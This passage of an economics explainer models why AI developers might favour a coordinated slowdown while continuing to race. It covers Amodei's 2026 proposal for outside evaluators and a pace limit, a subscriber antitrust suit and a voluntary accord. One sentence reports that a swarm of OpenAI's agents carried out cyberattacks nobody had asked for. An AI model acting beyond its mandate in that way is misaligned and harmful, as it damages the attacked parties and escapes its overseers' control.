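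In that model, a firm that stops developing new technology still profits from the technology it already has. Suppose two developers each earn 10 a year from their existing AI systems and value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. As long as either keeps developing, there is a 5 percent chance each year of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If only one continues, it earns 14 a year and the other earns 6.

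| | Value to a firm that stops | Value to a firm that continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 90 | – |
| Only one stops | 35 | 83 |
| Neither stops | – | 59 |

Each firm would rather stop if it is sure the other will, because 90 is more than 83, but would rather continue if the other is going to, because 59 is more than 35. This would explain why both executives said they would prefer a slowdown while their companies kept racing. But executives can support a pause that nobody expects to happen without having to slow down, so the statements are weak evidence of what either company would do.

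If continuing alone brought in 16 a year instead of 14, it would be worth about 94, and each firm would continue even if the other stopped. Then trust would not be enough, and the firms would need an enforceable agreement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei proposed a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this on its own. The next step, a common limit on the pace of progress, would require the companies to coordinate.

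The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly supported the proposals the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

### Why a joint slowdown could protect profits

Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without taking away their commercial advantage. It might even make them richer. The developer in an earlier example spends $8 billion on each model and earns $10 billion in the six months before followers catch up, a rent of $4 billion a year.

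Suppose all developers, including the followers, agree to move at half the speed. Each model then lasts a year and earns $20 billion but still costs $8 billion, so the rent rises to $12 billion a year. The developer has three times as much to lose in a disaster and twice as long to test each model. If the franchise-value hypothesis is right, the developer should be more careful for both reasons.

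But if the followers don't join the agreement, they still catch up after six months, so the developer earns only $10 billion from a model that has to last all year, and its rent falls to $2 billion. Makers of open-weight models and foreign developers could therefore ruin an agreement among the leading American companies. An agreement is easier to reach and check among four companies than among forty, which is another argument for having fewer.

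Some of the higher profits would come from customers, who would wait twice as long for each improvement. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from making such agreements, whatever their reasons.

### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On September 18, 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that this reduces what subscribers get for their money. The plaintiffs cite the leaders' statements of September 12 and the employees' statement from July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

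The subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety. They object to companies doing so together, which they say replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". Their lead lawyer argued that private agreements between powerful companies would make AI more dangerous. But a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to competitors, which is the problem the executives said they were trying to solve.

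Companies that publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily made an agreement, and the court will have to decide whether these companies did. The threat of a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if the companies would win. Felstead warned of this in 2025 and listed several kinds of joint work that might need legal protection, including shared safety tests, reports of accidents and an agreement to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Sharing test results restricts competition much less than agreeing when to release products.

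Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin the work. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could help companies check each other's promises, but an accord on those terms doesn't remove the pressure to move fast.

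In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside evaluators and limit how fast developers could let AI improve itself. The subscribers say they don't object to companies asking for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. If Congress set the pace of development, American developers would not need to agree on one themselves, and none could gain by exceeding it. Developers in other countries still could, so Amodei also wants the United States to seek international coordination, including with China.
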